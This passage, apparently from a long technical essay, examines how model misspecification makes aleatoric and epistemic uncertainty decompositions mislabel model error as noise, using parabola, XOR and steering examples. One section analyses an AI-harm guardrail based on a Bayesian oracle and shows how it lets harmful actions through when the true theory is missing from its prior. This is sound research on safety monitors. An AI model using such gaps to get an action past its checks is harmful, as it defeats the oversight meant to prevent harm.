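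These results describe the best-fitting parameters. A posterior that has not yet concentrated may be unreliable, as Grünwald and van Ommen's own experiments show.

### Noise that may depend on the input

Many regression models estimate a separate variance s²(x) for each input. The calculation above then applies at each x. Given a predicted mean f(x), a true mean μ(x) and a true noise variance σ²(x), the variance with the lowest expected log-loss is

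s²(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

Jiménez and colleagues give this formula for networks that output a mean and a variance. They add that common changes to the training procedure may improve the predicted mean but do not remove the squared error from the variance. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) likewise warns that a model can learn too large a variance when it gets the conditional mean wrong.

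In this kind of model, the total uncertainty is correct at every input because the fitted variance equals the expected squared error of the prediction, so users would correctly see where the model predicts poorly. But once the posterior has concentrated, the decomposition labels all of this uncertainty aleatoric, and the places where the line misses the parabola look like places with noisy data.

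Letting the variance depend on x also changes the line fitted to the parabola. A single variance weights all squared errors equally, but a large s²(x) reduces the penalty for a large error at x, so the model can lower its expected log-loss by fitting some inputs closely and others poorly. If s²(x) can be any function, the best line is still flat but drops from 1/3 to about 0.15. The fitted variance is then about 0.03 at x = 0 and about 0.73 at x = ±1. The mean squared error, and with it the average variance attributed to noise, rises from 0.099 to 0.132, even though the expected log-loss falls by about 0.30 nats.

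In *Anchoring Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Li, Qiu and Shi define aleatoric uncertainty relative to the theoretically optimal predictor and propose a four-term decomposition in which the error has its own term, model bias. For the parabola, the optimal predictor is x², so computing the bias requires information that the straight-line model lacks.

### Reported entropy equals expected log-loss

The same result holds for entropy, and it covers classification as well. Take the best-fitting forecast p(y | x) and raise it to a power α, rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one:

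p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z_α(x)

Here Z_α(x) is the sum of p(y | x)^α over the outcomes, or the integral if y is continuous. Values of α above 1 make every forecast sharper, and values below 1 make it flatter. The expected log-loss of the changed forecast is

L(α) = −α E[ln p(y | x)] + E[ln Z_α(x)]

where the averages use the true distribution of inputs and outcomes. Differentiating at α = 1 gives

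L′(1) = expected log-loss − average reported entropy

The average reported entropy is the entropy of the forecast p(y | x), averaged over inputs. If the model contains these sharper and flatter versions of its best forecast, the derivative must be zero, since otherwise one of them would have a lower loss. The reported entropy then equals the expected log-loss. Because expected log-loss is entropy plus KL divergence, this gives

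average reported entropy = true conditional entropy + KL divergence

Linear regression with a free variance meets the condition, because raising a Gaussian density to the power α only changes its variance from s² to s²/α. Logistic regression meets it too, because raising both probabilities to the power α multiplies the log-odds by α, which is the same as multiplying all the weights by α.

As the posterior concentrates, the aleatoric estimate approaches the entropy of the best-fitting forecast. It therefore ends up above the true conditional entropy by the full KL divergence, on average over inputs.

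For the parabola, the reported entropy is ½ ln(2πe × 0.0989) = 0.262 nats. The true conditional entropy is ½ ln(2πe × 0.01) = −0.884 nats. (The entropy of a continuous outcome can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) The average KL divergence from the true distribution to the best-fitting one is ½ ln(0.0989/0.01) = 1.146 nats, so the identity holds:

0.262 = −0.884 + 1.146

For XOR, the best-fitting model reports 1 bit of entropy, the true conditional entropy is zero, and the KL divergence is 1 bit:

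1 = 0 + 1

All of the reported noise is model error. A user who saw only the two estimates could not tell this data set from one labeled by fair coin flips.

Alamri and colleagues ran a less extreme version of this test. They generated binary labels from a known distribution with a curved class boundary and fitted a logistic regression, whose boundary is straight. As the sample grew, the average entropy of the forecasts settled above the true entropy. By the identity, the gap equals the KL divergence when there is no penalty on the weights, so it cannot be negative. The extra entropy disappeared when they replaced the logistic regression with a sufficiently wide neural network. More generally, *JUCAL* (2026) argues that an ensemble of overly restricted models counts approximation error as aleatoric uncertainty, and that this discrepancy vanishes when the models are expressive enough.

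### What the identity leaves out

A misspecified model can inflate the noise estimate in the entropy decomposition but not in the variance decomposition. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a car at a fork, where steering either left or right is correct. Suppose the two correct steering angles are −1 and 1, each equally likely, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1.01, which are the true mean and variance, so the variance decomposition estimates the noise correctly. But the entropy of that Gaussian is 1.42 nats, while the true entropy is −0.19 nats. The Gaussian puts most of its probability between the two correct angles, and the entropy decomposition counts the resulting KL divergence of 1.61 nats as noise.

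Regularization breaks the equality between entropy and log-loss. If training adds a penalty λ‖w‖²/2 to the average log-loss of a logistic regression, where w contains the penalized weights, the same derivative shows that

reported entropy = expected log-loss + λ‖w‖²

The penalty keeps the weights smaller than the loss alone would make them, so the forecasts are too uncertain. This excess uncertainty is estimation bias, not model error. A Gaussian prior acts like such a penalty, with λ proportional to 1/n, so its effect disappears in large samples.

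Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a language model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log-loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) fits a one-parameter family around an existing model to make the two match, and proves that this can also improve the model. The parameter has the same role as α above.

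A language model can satisfy the identity when predicting the next word of human text but violate it over whole passages, because it generates those passages from its own earlier words. Cao and colleagues tested models with up to about 70 billion parameters and found that entropy per step rose further above the log-loss as the generated text grew longer. Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log-loss, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. The identity holds only for the forecasts and data used to minimize the log-loss.

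### When the noise variance is fixed

A model with a fixed noise variance cannot adjust α to account for the error. Suppose we measure the noise in the parabola example and fix s² at its true value, 0.01. The best line is still a = 1/3, b = 0, and the mutual information still follows the formula derived above, so the epistemic estimate still falls to zero. The aleatoric estimate is now correct at 0.01. The total is therefore 0.01, but the mean squared error is 0.099, because neither estimate includes the model error of 0.089.

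The forecasts are much worse than before. A 95% interval now runs from 0.14 to 0.53 and contains only about 38% of outcomes. The reported entropy is −0.88 nats, but the expected log-loss is 3.56 nats. The difference, 4.44 nats, is the KL divergence, and none of it enters the aleatoric estimate.

This situation is common when a fast model replaces a slow simulation. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) studies models fitted to quantum-chemistry calculations, whose outputs are almost deterministic. It treats the small noise variance as a known property of the simulation instead of fitting it. With enough data, the parameter uncertainty vanishes and the extra log-loss is the mean squared model error divided by twice the noise variance. For the parabola, this gives 0.0889/(2 × 0.01) = 4.44 nats, the value above. As the noise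 goes to zero, the extra loss grows without limit, while the total predicted uncertainty goes to zero.

Training by squared error amounts to assuming Gaussian noise with a fixed variance, but leaves the value of that variance unspecified. Cervera and colleagues note that people often choose it arbitrarily. Setting it to 1 for the parabola makes the aleatoric estimate 100 times the true noise variance. This overestimate comes from the choice of 1 and would be the same however well the line fit.

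### When the noise estimate is too low

Misspecification can also make the aleatoric estimate smaller than the true noise. If a coin is fair but the model allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the true entropy is 1 bit, while the entropy at either allowed bias is 0.72 bits. The aleatoric estimate is therefore 0.72 bits whichever bias the posterior favours. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) notes that the posterior can keep switching between the two biases, but this does not change the estimate.

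Before the first toss, the total is the correct 1 bit, with 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty (the mutual information). By the time one bias has 99% of the posterior weight, the mutual information is down to 0.012 bits. The aleatoric estimate is still 0.72 bits, so the total has fallen by the same amount as the mutual information. The expected log-loss under either bias is 1.32 bits, so the model underestimates both the randomness of the coin and its own error.

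The identity fails here because neither bias can move toward one half, which would lower the loss. Whether the noise estimate is too low or too high depends on the coin. If the true probability of heads were 0.95, the posterior would settle on 0.8 and the noise estimate would still be 0.72 bits, well above the true entropy of 0.29 bits. It would also exceed the expected log-loss of 0.42 bits, which is the sum of the true noise and the model error.

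Alamri and colleagues prove the general version: the best model in a class may have higher or lower average entropy than the true distribution, and any difference implies misspecification. But a misspecified model can also have the correct entropy. A model that fixes the probability of heads at 0.3 has the same entropy as a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, even though it predicts mostly tails.

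## What "irreducible" means and which decisions depend on it

According to premise 4, users read the aleatoric estimate as noise that no further data can remove. This is nearly true for the line fitted to the parabola, if the new data are of the same kind. Increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 observations lowers the mean squared error by only about 0.0025, whereas adding a cx² term to the model lowers it by about 0.089. Whether the uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on whether one can change the model or only collect more of the same data.

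### What may change

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on engineering risk, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeler sees none. By that test, the straight line's error is aleatory until somebody plots the residuals and notices the curve. The label records the modeler's judgment, so a modeler who trusts the line can't use it to discover that the line is wrong.

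Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as relative to a fixed setting: the possible inputs, the possible outcomes, the model class and the distribution of the data. Changing the setting can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, or the reverse. In their example, two classes overlap when only one feature is available and separate when a second is added. *JUCAL* likewise describes measuring additional features as a way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

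XOR shows both kinds of change. If someone records only x₁, the label is as unpredictable as a fair coin, so a logistic regression on x₁ is well-specified and correctly reports 1 bit of noise. Recording x₂ as well reduces the label's true entropy to zero. A logistic regression on both inputs without an interaction term still reports 1 bit, but all of it is now model error, which only adding the interaction term will remove.

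Some uncertainty would remain after any such change. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* gives the example of radioactive decay, which is random by physical law, so no richer model would make it predictable. "Aleatoric" therefore covers both this kind of randomness and whatever a particular model leaves unexplained.

Whether uncertainty can be reduced also depends on where the data come from. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) considers training data in which the input X is always 0 and the labels are fair coin flips. The task is to predict the label at X = 1, which equals a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training data contain no information about the hidden bit, so the mutual information stays at 1 bit however large the sample grows. Observing a single label at X = 1 would reduce it to 0.

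This uncertainty is epistemic under the standard measure but not under the common definition, which defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both. He therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples of the same kind reduce and a part that only a different source of data reduces. In practice, the boundary between these parts is gradual. If one training input in a thousand were at X = 1, the expected mutual information after 1,000 samples would still be 0.37 bits.

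Mutual information is positive for Young's learner, which has a correct model but lacks the right data, and zero in the XOR example, where the data are sufficient but the model is wrong.

### Competing definitions

Most authors agree that the 0.089 of squared error in the parabola example is not noise, but they disagree about what to call it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. Approximation uncertainty concerns the gap between the learned predictor and the best one in the model class, and it shrinks with more data. Model uncertainty concerns the gap between the best predictor in the class and the best possible predictor, and it includes the 0.089. The first name can be confusing, because "approximation error" usually refers to the second gap. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that model uncertainty is very hard to quantify, since a learner would have to weigh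 entire model classes against each other. They think model uncertainty essentially disappears for very flexible methods.

Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The table pairs each with an ordinary way of reducing it.

| Source | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The truth lies outside the model class | A different or larger model class |
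| Estimation bias | Finite data and regularization pull the average fit away from the best one | More data, weaker regularization |
| Data uncertainty | Another sample would have given another fit | More data |
| Procedural uncertainty | Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights | Averaging over several training runs |
| Distributional uncertainty | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Data from the new conditions |

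Jiménez and colleagues argue that methods based on a distribution over forecasts cannot include the first two sources, because calculating either requires the true distribution. For safety-critical uses, they recommend treating the epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. For XOR, the lower bound is valid but equals zero, even though a better model would remove one bit of uncertainty.

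Authors often leave the matter open. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) describes three attitudes. Some authors use a model class large enough to contain the truth, so they can safely ignore misspecification. Others ignore it even though their model is wrong, which Kato and colleagues consider the most common case. A third group counts misspecification as part of epistemic uncertainty. As a result, the same term can refer to different quantities, as when "model uncertainty" means uncertainty about the parameters in some papers and about the model class in others.

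In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two terms, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", are not enough to describe all the quantities people want to discuss. They start from a decision and its loss function, and define the uncertainty in a forecast as the lowest expected loss achievable if the forecast were right. This is the variance for squared error and the entropy for log-loss. The reducible part is how much this uncertainty is expected to fall after unlimited further data, and the irreducible part is what remains. Calculating these parts requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data.

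The irreducible part for the parabola is 0.099 under squared error, with Bayesian updating of the straight line and inputs spread evenly over the interval. Adding the term cx² to the model lowers it to 0.01. Keeping the straight line but taking 90% of the measurements at the two ends of the interval, with the rest spread evenly, lowers it to 0.059. A well-specified model with exact updating would reach the same limit under any policy for choosing inputs that covers them densely, but Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that misspecification makes the limit depend on the policy.

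This definition is the most exact, but it no longer treats "irreducible" as a description of the world. The second line is further from the parabola over most of the interval, so the fall from 0.099 to 0.059 does not mean better forecasts. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on keeping a model's uncertainty separate from its accuracy, and on testing accuracy against outside data.

In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie and colleagues call the uncertainty that comes from misspecification "irreducible" because more data of the same kind does not remove it. They want a posterior that stays spread out when the model is wrong, so that this uncertainty remains visible as disagreement between parameter values. Someone who reads the aleatoric estimate as noise would also call the 0.089 irreducible, but would attribute it to noise in the world rather than to a deficient model.

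Much of this disagreement disappears once people specify what is held fixed. Premise 4 describes a mistake only when someone infers "nothing will help" from "more of this data will not help".

### When the total is right

If the total uncertainty is correct, how a formula divides it may not seem to matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often object along these lines, arguing that an agent forced to decide now needs only the forecast and that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant.

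Engineers have also asked whether the labels matter. PNNL, a US national laboratory, set out to test this in a study of the pressure at which cracked welds fail. Its simulation has an outer loop that draws values for the epistemic quantities and an inner loop that draws values for the aleatory ones. Moving a quantity from one loop to the other cannot change the overall probability of failure, which is an average over both loops. It does change how much the failure probability calculated for each outer draw varies, and a reader would take this variation for the uncertainty that better knowledge could reduce.

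The objection holds for a forced decision, but it assumes that the total is correct for the case at hand. For the line with a single noise variance, the total is correct only on average.

Even when the total uncertainty is right everywhere, whether it is labeled irreducible matters when there are other options, such as waiting or learning more. Suppose a correct guess earns a dollar. A forecast of even odds earns 50 cents on average, whether the outcome comes from a fair coin or from XOR under the wrong model. A better model is worth up to 50 cents per guess for XOR and nothing for the coin. The forecast is the same in both cases, so a buyer can't use it to decide what to pay for a better model.

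The right response to uncertainty in a prediction depends on its source. A user can collect more data if there is too little, or change the model if it is wrong. If the source is noise, the user can either accept the risk or look for a new input to measure. A user who mistakes model error for noise will accept a risk that one extra term could remove. The opposite mistake leads the user to keep adding terms that fit chance variation.

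### Choosing which labels to collect

BALD selects the inputs with the highest mutual information to label next. In the XOR example, all four inputs get the same score, about 2.2/n bits after n evenly spread labels, which approaches zero as n grows. At finite n, any small differences only favour the input with the fewest labels, which keeps the label counts even and the fitted weights near zero. A rule that stops when the highest score falls below 0.001 bits would end the search after about 2,200 labels, when the classifier would still be wrong half the time.

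The method could not have helped by choosing better inputs, because the problem lies in the model. One label for each of the four combinations already determines the whole rule, and a model with an interaction term could learn it from those four examples.

Ranking inputs by total entropy would not help either, because every input scores 1 bit. Unlike coin flips, XOR always gives the same label when an input is repeated, but neither score reflects this difference.

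BALD still has a good record in practice. Bickford Smith and colleagues show experiments in which it led to better predictions than choosing inputs by total entropy. They suggest that it works because it approximates how much information the next label will provide about the model's parameters. In a misspecified model, the predictions may be poor even when the parameters are already well known. Young identifies another weakness, which also affects correct models. An observation can be very informative about a hidden quantity but useless for the prediction that matters, and BALD's score does not subtract this redundant information.

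### Designing experiments with a wrong model

Bayesian experimental design uses the same quantity, called expected information gain, to decide what to measure. For a straight line with a single noise variance, the variance of the predicted mean is largest at one end of the interval, whatever the data so far. Maximizing expected information gain therefore places every measurement at x = −1 or x = 1. The parabola has height 1 at both ends, so the best line through the data is y = 1, which matches the parabola exactly at those two points. The fitted noise variance settles at the true value of 0.01, and the epistemic estimate goes to zero.

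At x = 0 the line is wrong by 1, ten of its reported standard deviations, and the mean squared model error over the interval is 0.533. Evenly spread measurements would have given 0.089. Here the data show no sign of a problem, and the error does not enter the noise estimate at all, because the experimenter never measures where the line is wrong.

Letting the noise variance depend on x reverses the preference. After evenly spread measurements, the fitted variance is 0.73 at the ends but 0.01 where the line crosses the parabola. If measurements are scored only by what they reveal about the line, one near the crossing point now scores nearly 20 times as high as one at the ends. The rule treats the ends as too noisy to be worth measuring, although the true noise is the same everywhere.

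Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse this problem by splitting the error of a fitted predictor f̂ into three terms. Let f* be the true function and f̄ the best predictor in the model class for the inputs on which the model will have to work. Then, averaging over those inputs,

E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

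The first term is the model error, which no choice of training data can change. The second is the distance between the fitted predictor and the best one available. The third is positive if these two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative if they tend to cancel. With all measurements at the ends of the interval, the terms for the parabola are 0.089, 0.444 and 0.

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the total error for finite model classes. The bound multiplies the model error by the largest ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in training, so it becomes useless when the design avoids inputs that matter later. As a remedy, they multiply the information gain by two factors, one that favours inputs similar to those in later use and one intended to make the errors cancel.

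They tested this on three problems with misspecified models: fitting a line to a quadratic curve, locating sources of sound, and choosing when to take blood samples after giving a drug. The full method had the lowest error in all three. In the first, information gain combined with resemblance also beat both information gain alone and random choice. In the other two, however, the full method chose the least representative inputs, so resemblance doesn't fully explain the results.

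The intended cancellation cannot explain the result for the line either. When the model is linear in its parameters, f̄ − f* is uncorrelated with every function the model can express, so the third term is zero. In all three problems, the method does not change the first term, because it changes the data and not the model. Any gain for the line must therefore have come from the second term.

Other recent work changes the inference as well. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) considers outliers and wrong assumptions about the noise, which are different forms of misspecification from a wrong curve. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) argues that putting generalized posteriors into the information gain is ad hoc. It proposes deriving both the design and the inference from a single decision problem in which the design must do well in the worst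 case.

### Declining to answer and asking a person

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) compares two Bayesian rules for when a model should decline to answer. Under the first, the model declines if its expected loss, which reflects total uncertainty, exceeds a threshold; the second uses expected regret instead. Regret is the extra loss compared with an ideal predictor that knows the true parameter. Expected regret equals the variance of the predicted mean for squared error and the mutual information for log-loss, so the second rule uses the standard estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

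They illustrate the rules with a straight line whose noise grows with x, fitted to ten observations. Under the rule based on total uncertainty, with their threshold of 2, the model declines to answer for at least 87% of inputs, because the noise variance alone exceeds 2 for those inputs. Under the rule based on regret, the model answers where the data determine the line precisely and declines far from the data. The regret rule is better for finding where the training data are insufficient.

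Franc and Paplham assume that the model contains the true distribution. Without that assumption, the formula compares the prediction with the best one the model can express, so it omits model error. On XOR, the expected regret goes to zero for every input, so a classifier using the regret rule answers every question and gets half of them wrong. Under the rule based on total uncertainty, the expected error rate is one half, so the classifier declines every question if the penalty for declining is less than that.

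The total uncertainty is a safer guide here, but only if it is right for each input. Suppose the model declines to predict on the parabola when it expects a squared error above 0.2. The line with a single noise variance reports 0.099 everywhere, so it never declines, even at the ends, where its true squared error is 0.454. If the variance can depend on x, the model correctly declines for |x| above about 0.77.

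*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) proposes judging uncertainty estimates by the regret on the inputs on which a model does not abstain. It too assumes that one of the model's parameter values is the true one, so the best predictor in the model is also the best possible one. For a misspecified model the two differ, and an evaluation has to state which one it measures regret against. On XOR, the regret is zero against the best logistic regression and one bit against the true rule.

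When a system decides whether to refer a case to a person, the source of the uncertainty matters more than its size. A doctor or engineer cannot predict a fair coin, but they can help if they know something the model does not. Anyone can solve XOR, for example, after seeing four examples. If the decomposition labels the model's uncertainty in such cases as noise, a system that refers only epistemic cases will fail to refer exactly the ones a person could have resolved. A system that refers all uncertain cases will include them, but it will also send people questions that nobody can answer.

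### A safety bound that needs the truth in the prior

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which proposes a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if it is too likely to cause harm. The true probability of harm is unknown, so they look for an upper bound that a learner can estimate. The learner updates a posterior over a countable set of theories about the world, each of which predicts how likely harm is in a given situation.

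Their first bound applies to independent observations from a fixed distribution. For each candidate action, the guardrail finds a pessimistic but still plausible theory, the one with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this theory predicts. The proof requires that the true theory is in the set of theories considered and has positive prior probability, so that it eventually becomes the most probable.

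A second bound drops the requirement of independent observations. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The highest probability of harm among the kept theories is then an upper bound on the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at all times, provided that

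α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

If the true theory has zero prior probability, the right side is zero and no positive α satisfies the condition. A weaker bound in the paper divides by the same prior probability, so it becomes infinite. Neither result guarantees anything in this case.

Part of the first result still holds when the true theory is not among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior still settles on the closest theories. If there is a single closest theory, the same argument shows that the guardrail's bound is eventually at least as high as the probability of harm that this theory predicts. The argument does not establish how far the closest theory is from the truth for the action in question.

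A variant of XOR shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an action causes harm when exactly one of two conditions holds. Each of the two harmful combinations makes up 1% of the observations, and each of the two safe ones makes up 49%. The theories are a finite set of logistic regressions with no interaction term, and the set includes the best-fitting regression of that kind. This best fit predicts a 2% probability of harm for all four combinations. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on it, and more pessimistic theories lose their weight. A guardrail that blocks actions with a predicted probability of harm above 5% will then allow actions that are certain to cause harm.

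The average KL divergence of the best theory from the truth is only 0.14 bits in this example, because harmful combinations are rare. A model can fit well on average and still fail in the few situations that a guardrail exists to catch. If the set also included the correct rule, with any positive prior probability, the guardrail would block the harmful actions after seeing enough data.

The experiment in the paper does not test this failure, because the true theory is always among the candidates. An agent chooses among ten actions whose rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits, and an episode ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. The prior gives each of the 1,024 possible strings the same probability. For a guarantee with δ = 0.05, α must therefore be below 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues found that with α close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly all actions, so the agent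 caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent.

Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but also spreads the prior more thinly, which requires a lower α and makes the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether bounds based on partial explanations could avoid the need for a single theory that is right about everything.

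### What conformal prediction settles

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to set the width of a prediction interval. Even if the model is wrong, the interval is guaranteed to contain the outcome at a chosen rate, provided that new cases resemble the held-out ones. For the line fitted to the parabola with the noise variance fixed at 0.01, a conformal interval extends about 0.58 in each direction and contains 95% of outcomes, while the model's own interval contains 38%.

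Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish this average coverage from coverage at each input. The interval still contains only about 20% of outcomes at x = ±1, which is offset by higher coverage elsewhere. Jiménez and colleagues add that conformal prediction does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If the line were correct and noise produced the same spread of errors, the interval would have the same width.

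## Whether flexible neural networks escape the problem

The straight line and the logistic regression fail because they are too simple for their data. A neural network with two hidden units can approximate XOR arbitrarily closely, and a somewhat larger one can fit the parabola. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. Jiménez and colleagues accept on this basis that approximation error vanishes for many types of deep network. If so, a modern network would have no model error that could be mistaken for noise, and the argument would apply only to small models.

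But the theorems are about functions, such as the one that gives the mean of y at each x. They don't guarantee that outcomes are distributed around that mean as the model assumes, that the observations are independent as the likelihood assumes, or that training finds the right function from a finite sample. Any of these conditions can fail however large the network is.

### A flexible mean with a rigid distribution

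The objection is strong for classification. Classifiers usually end in a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities, so a large network can express any probabilities for a finite set of labels. Continuous outcomes have no standard equivalent. People usually assume a Gaussian, which has only one peak however many hidden units the network has.

Cervera and colleagues showed this in 2021 with one input and an outcome drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians. A network that assumed a Gaussian with fixed variance learned the correct mean, which lay between the two peaks, but its noise estimate was the value chosen in advance. A network that also output a variance learned the correct mean and variance, but could not reproduce the two peaks. The third model, a normalizing flow, passes a simple random variable through an invertible function whose parameters depend on the input.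 This lets it represent almost any distribution. It reproduced both peaks, so its entropy was a meaningful estimate of the noise wherever there were training data.

Cervera and colleagues then approximated a posterior over the weights of the fixed-variance network. As expected, the epistemic estimate vanished within the range of the training inputs, because the network had found the correct mean and no uncertainty about it remained. The forecast was still wrong, but neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric estimate reflected the error.

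In the steering example, the correct angles are close to −1 or 1. If the network assumes a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2 and contains almost none of them. Its expected log-loss is 49 nats, compared with −0.19 for the true distribution. The network would steer the car between the two lanes with high confidence. A network with a fitted variance would give a wide interval, but its mean would still point between the lanes. Samples from a flow would be usable steering angles, and a navigation system could choose between the two groups.

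A quick look at the data may not reveal the problem. Cervera and colleagues also built an example in which each of two outputs looked Gaussian on its own and the two appeared independent, but their joint distribution had two peaks. Plotting the outputs separately would have given no reason to doubt the usual assumptions.

Flows need more computation than simpler models and probably more data, so they may replace part of the model error they remove with estimation bias. Outside the range of the training inputs, the flow's uncertainty was as arbitrary as that of the simpler models.

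### Observations that are not independent

The driving data in the steering experiment came from a short recording, and Cervera and colleagues note that this violates the assumption of independent samples. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, but the likelihood multiplies their probabilities as if each frame were new evidence.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times and writes down each result ten times. A model that assumes independent tosses treats this as 1,000 tosses, so the posterior standard deviation of the bias is about 0.016 when it should be about 0.05, and the mutual information is about ten times too small. The noise estimate stays close to the correct value of 1 bit, and the estimated bias still converges to the true value with more real tosses. Repeated records like these make the epistemic estimate fall too fast, but unlike model error they do not inflate the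 noise estimate.

### Errors that training leaves behind

Jiménez and colleagues think estimation bias deserves more attention in deep learning than approximation error, because networks need regularization to learn from finite data.

They tested this on data generated by

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance x⁴. The inputs lie between 0 and 1 and are concentrated towards 1. Below x = 0.4 there is almost no noise, but the sine completes about seven and a half cycles. Above 0.4 it completes less than a fifth of a cycle, while the standard deviation of the noise rises to 1. A good decomposition should therefore give a high epistemic estimate on the left and a high aleatoric estimate on the right.

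Ten networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, formed a deep ensemble. Each network had four hidden layers of 100 units and output a mean and a variance. On the left, the ensemble's mean missed much of the oscillation. The aleatoric estimate there was well above the true noise, and the epistemic estimate was low.

The inflation fits the earlier formula, in which the learned variance equals the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. The derivation in the paper's appendix matches this formula, but the main text adds the noise variance to the expected squared error of the outcome, E[(y − f(x))²]. This counts the noise twice, because that error already includes it.

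The left side of this problem is very hard to learn because only about 3% of inputs fall below x = 0.1, where the sine completes six of its cycles. The largest training set had 500 observations, so only about 15 covered those six cycles. Unlike the parabola example, where data were plentiful but the model was wrong, this case has too little data. The epistemic estimate is meant to detect such a shortage, but it stayed low.

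Jiménez and colleagues found similar problems with other methods. They measured the bias of the mean by simulating new training sets and comparing the average prediction with the true function. The table gives averages over test inputs for training sets of 100 and 500 observations.

| Method | Bias of the mean | Epistemic variance | Error in the noise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.147 → 0.100 | 0.007 → 0.004 | 0.235 → 0.122 |
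| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.190 → 0.119 | 0.009 → 0.008 | 0.334 → 0.163 |
| Variational inference | 0.127 → 0.097 | 0.079 → 0.009 | 0.234 → 0.122 |
| Gaussian process | 0.194 → 0.172 | 0.008 → 0.008 | 0.308 → 0.152 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.133 → 0.115 | 4.211 → 0.487 | 0.800 → 0.187 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.179 → 0.129 | 2.131 → 0.378 | 7.870 → 1.936 |

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and treats the resulting networks as an ensemble. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, and the Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the weights of one trained network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weights from the posterior by simulation. A Gaussian process puts a distribution directly on functions.

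Jiménez and colleagues observe that the bias is often larger than the epistemic estimate. That estimate is a variance, so the bias should be compared with its square root. For the deep ensemble with 500 observations, the square root is about 0.06, below the bias of 0.10. Deep ensembles also miss the variation that a different training set would cause. For variational inference, the square root and the bias are about equal. The last two methods have far more epistemic variance than bias, which Jiménez and colleagues attribute to a failure to learn the function. Their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs used only 200 draws for a network with about 30,000 weights, so the runs provide little evidence about what the exact posterior would have done.

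They also write that more data do not correct the noise estimate on the left. The averages in the table can't confirm or refute this because they cover the whole range of inputs, but for most methods the error in the noise estimate roughly halves when the sample is five times larger. For a straight line fitted to a parabola, the corresponding error would stay the same.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on about 12,000 New York taxi trips, 1% of those available, to predict the logarithm of trip duration. Nobody knows the true noise in such data, so they used the average variance from five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips as a substitute. The deep ensemble's average noise variance was 0.1222, only 0.0004 away from that substitute. The gap was larger where the predictions were more biased, as the argument implies, but there was hardly any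 inflation on average. The substitute includes any error that the networks trained on all the trips still make, so the comparison can reveal only errors that a hundred times more data would remove.

In 2026, Li and colleagues presented a four-term decomposition at the machine learning conference ICML that would separate such errors from noise. Its terms are model bias, model variance, optimal spread and Bayes risk, which is the loss that even the best possible predictor incurs. The experimenters can calculate the bias for the sine problem, where they wrote the true function themselves, but not for the taxi data.

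### Disagreement among larger networks

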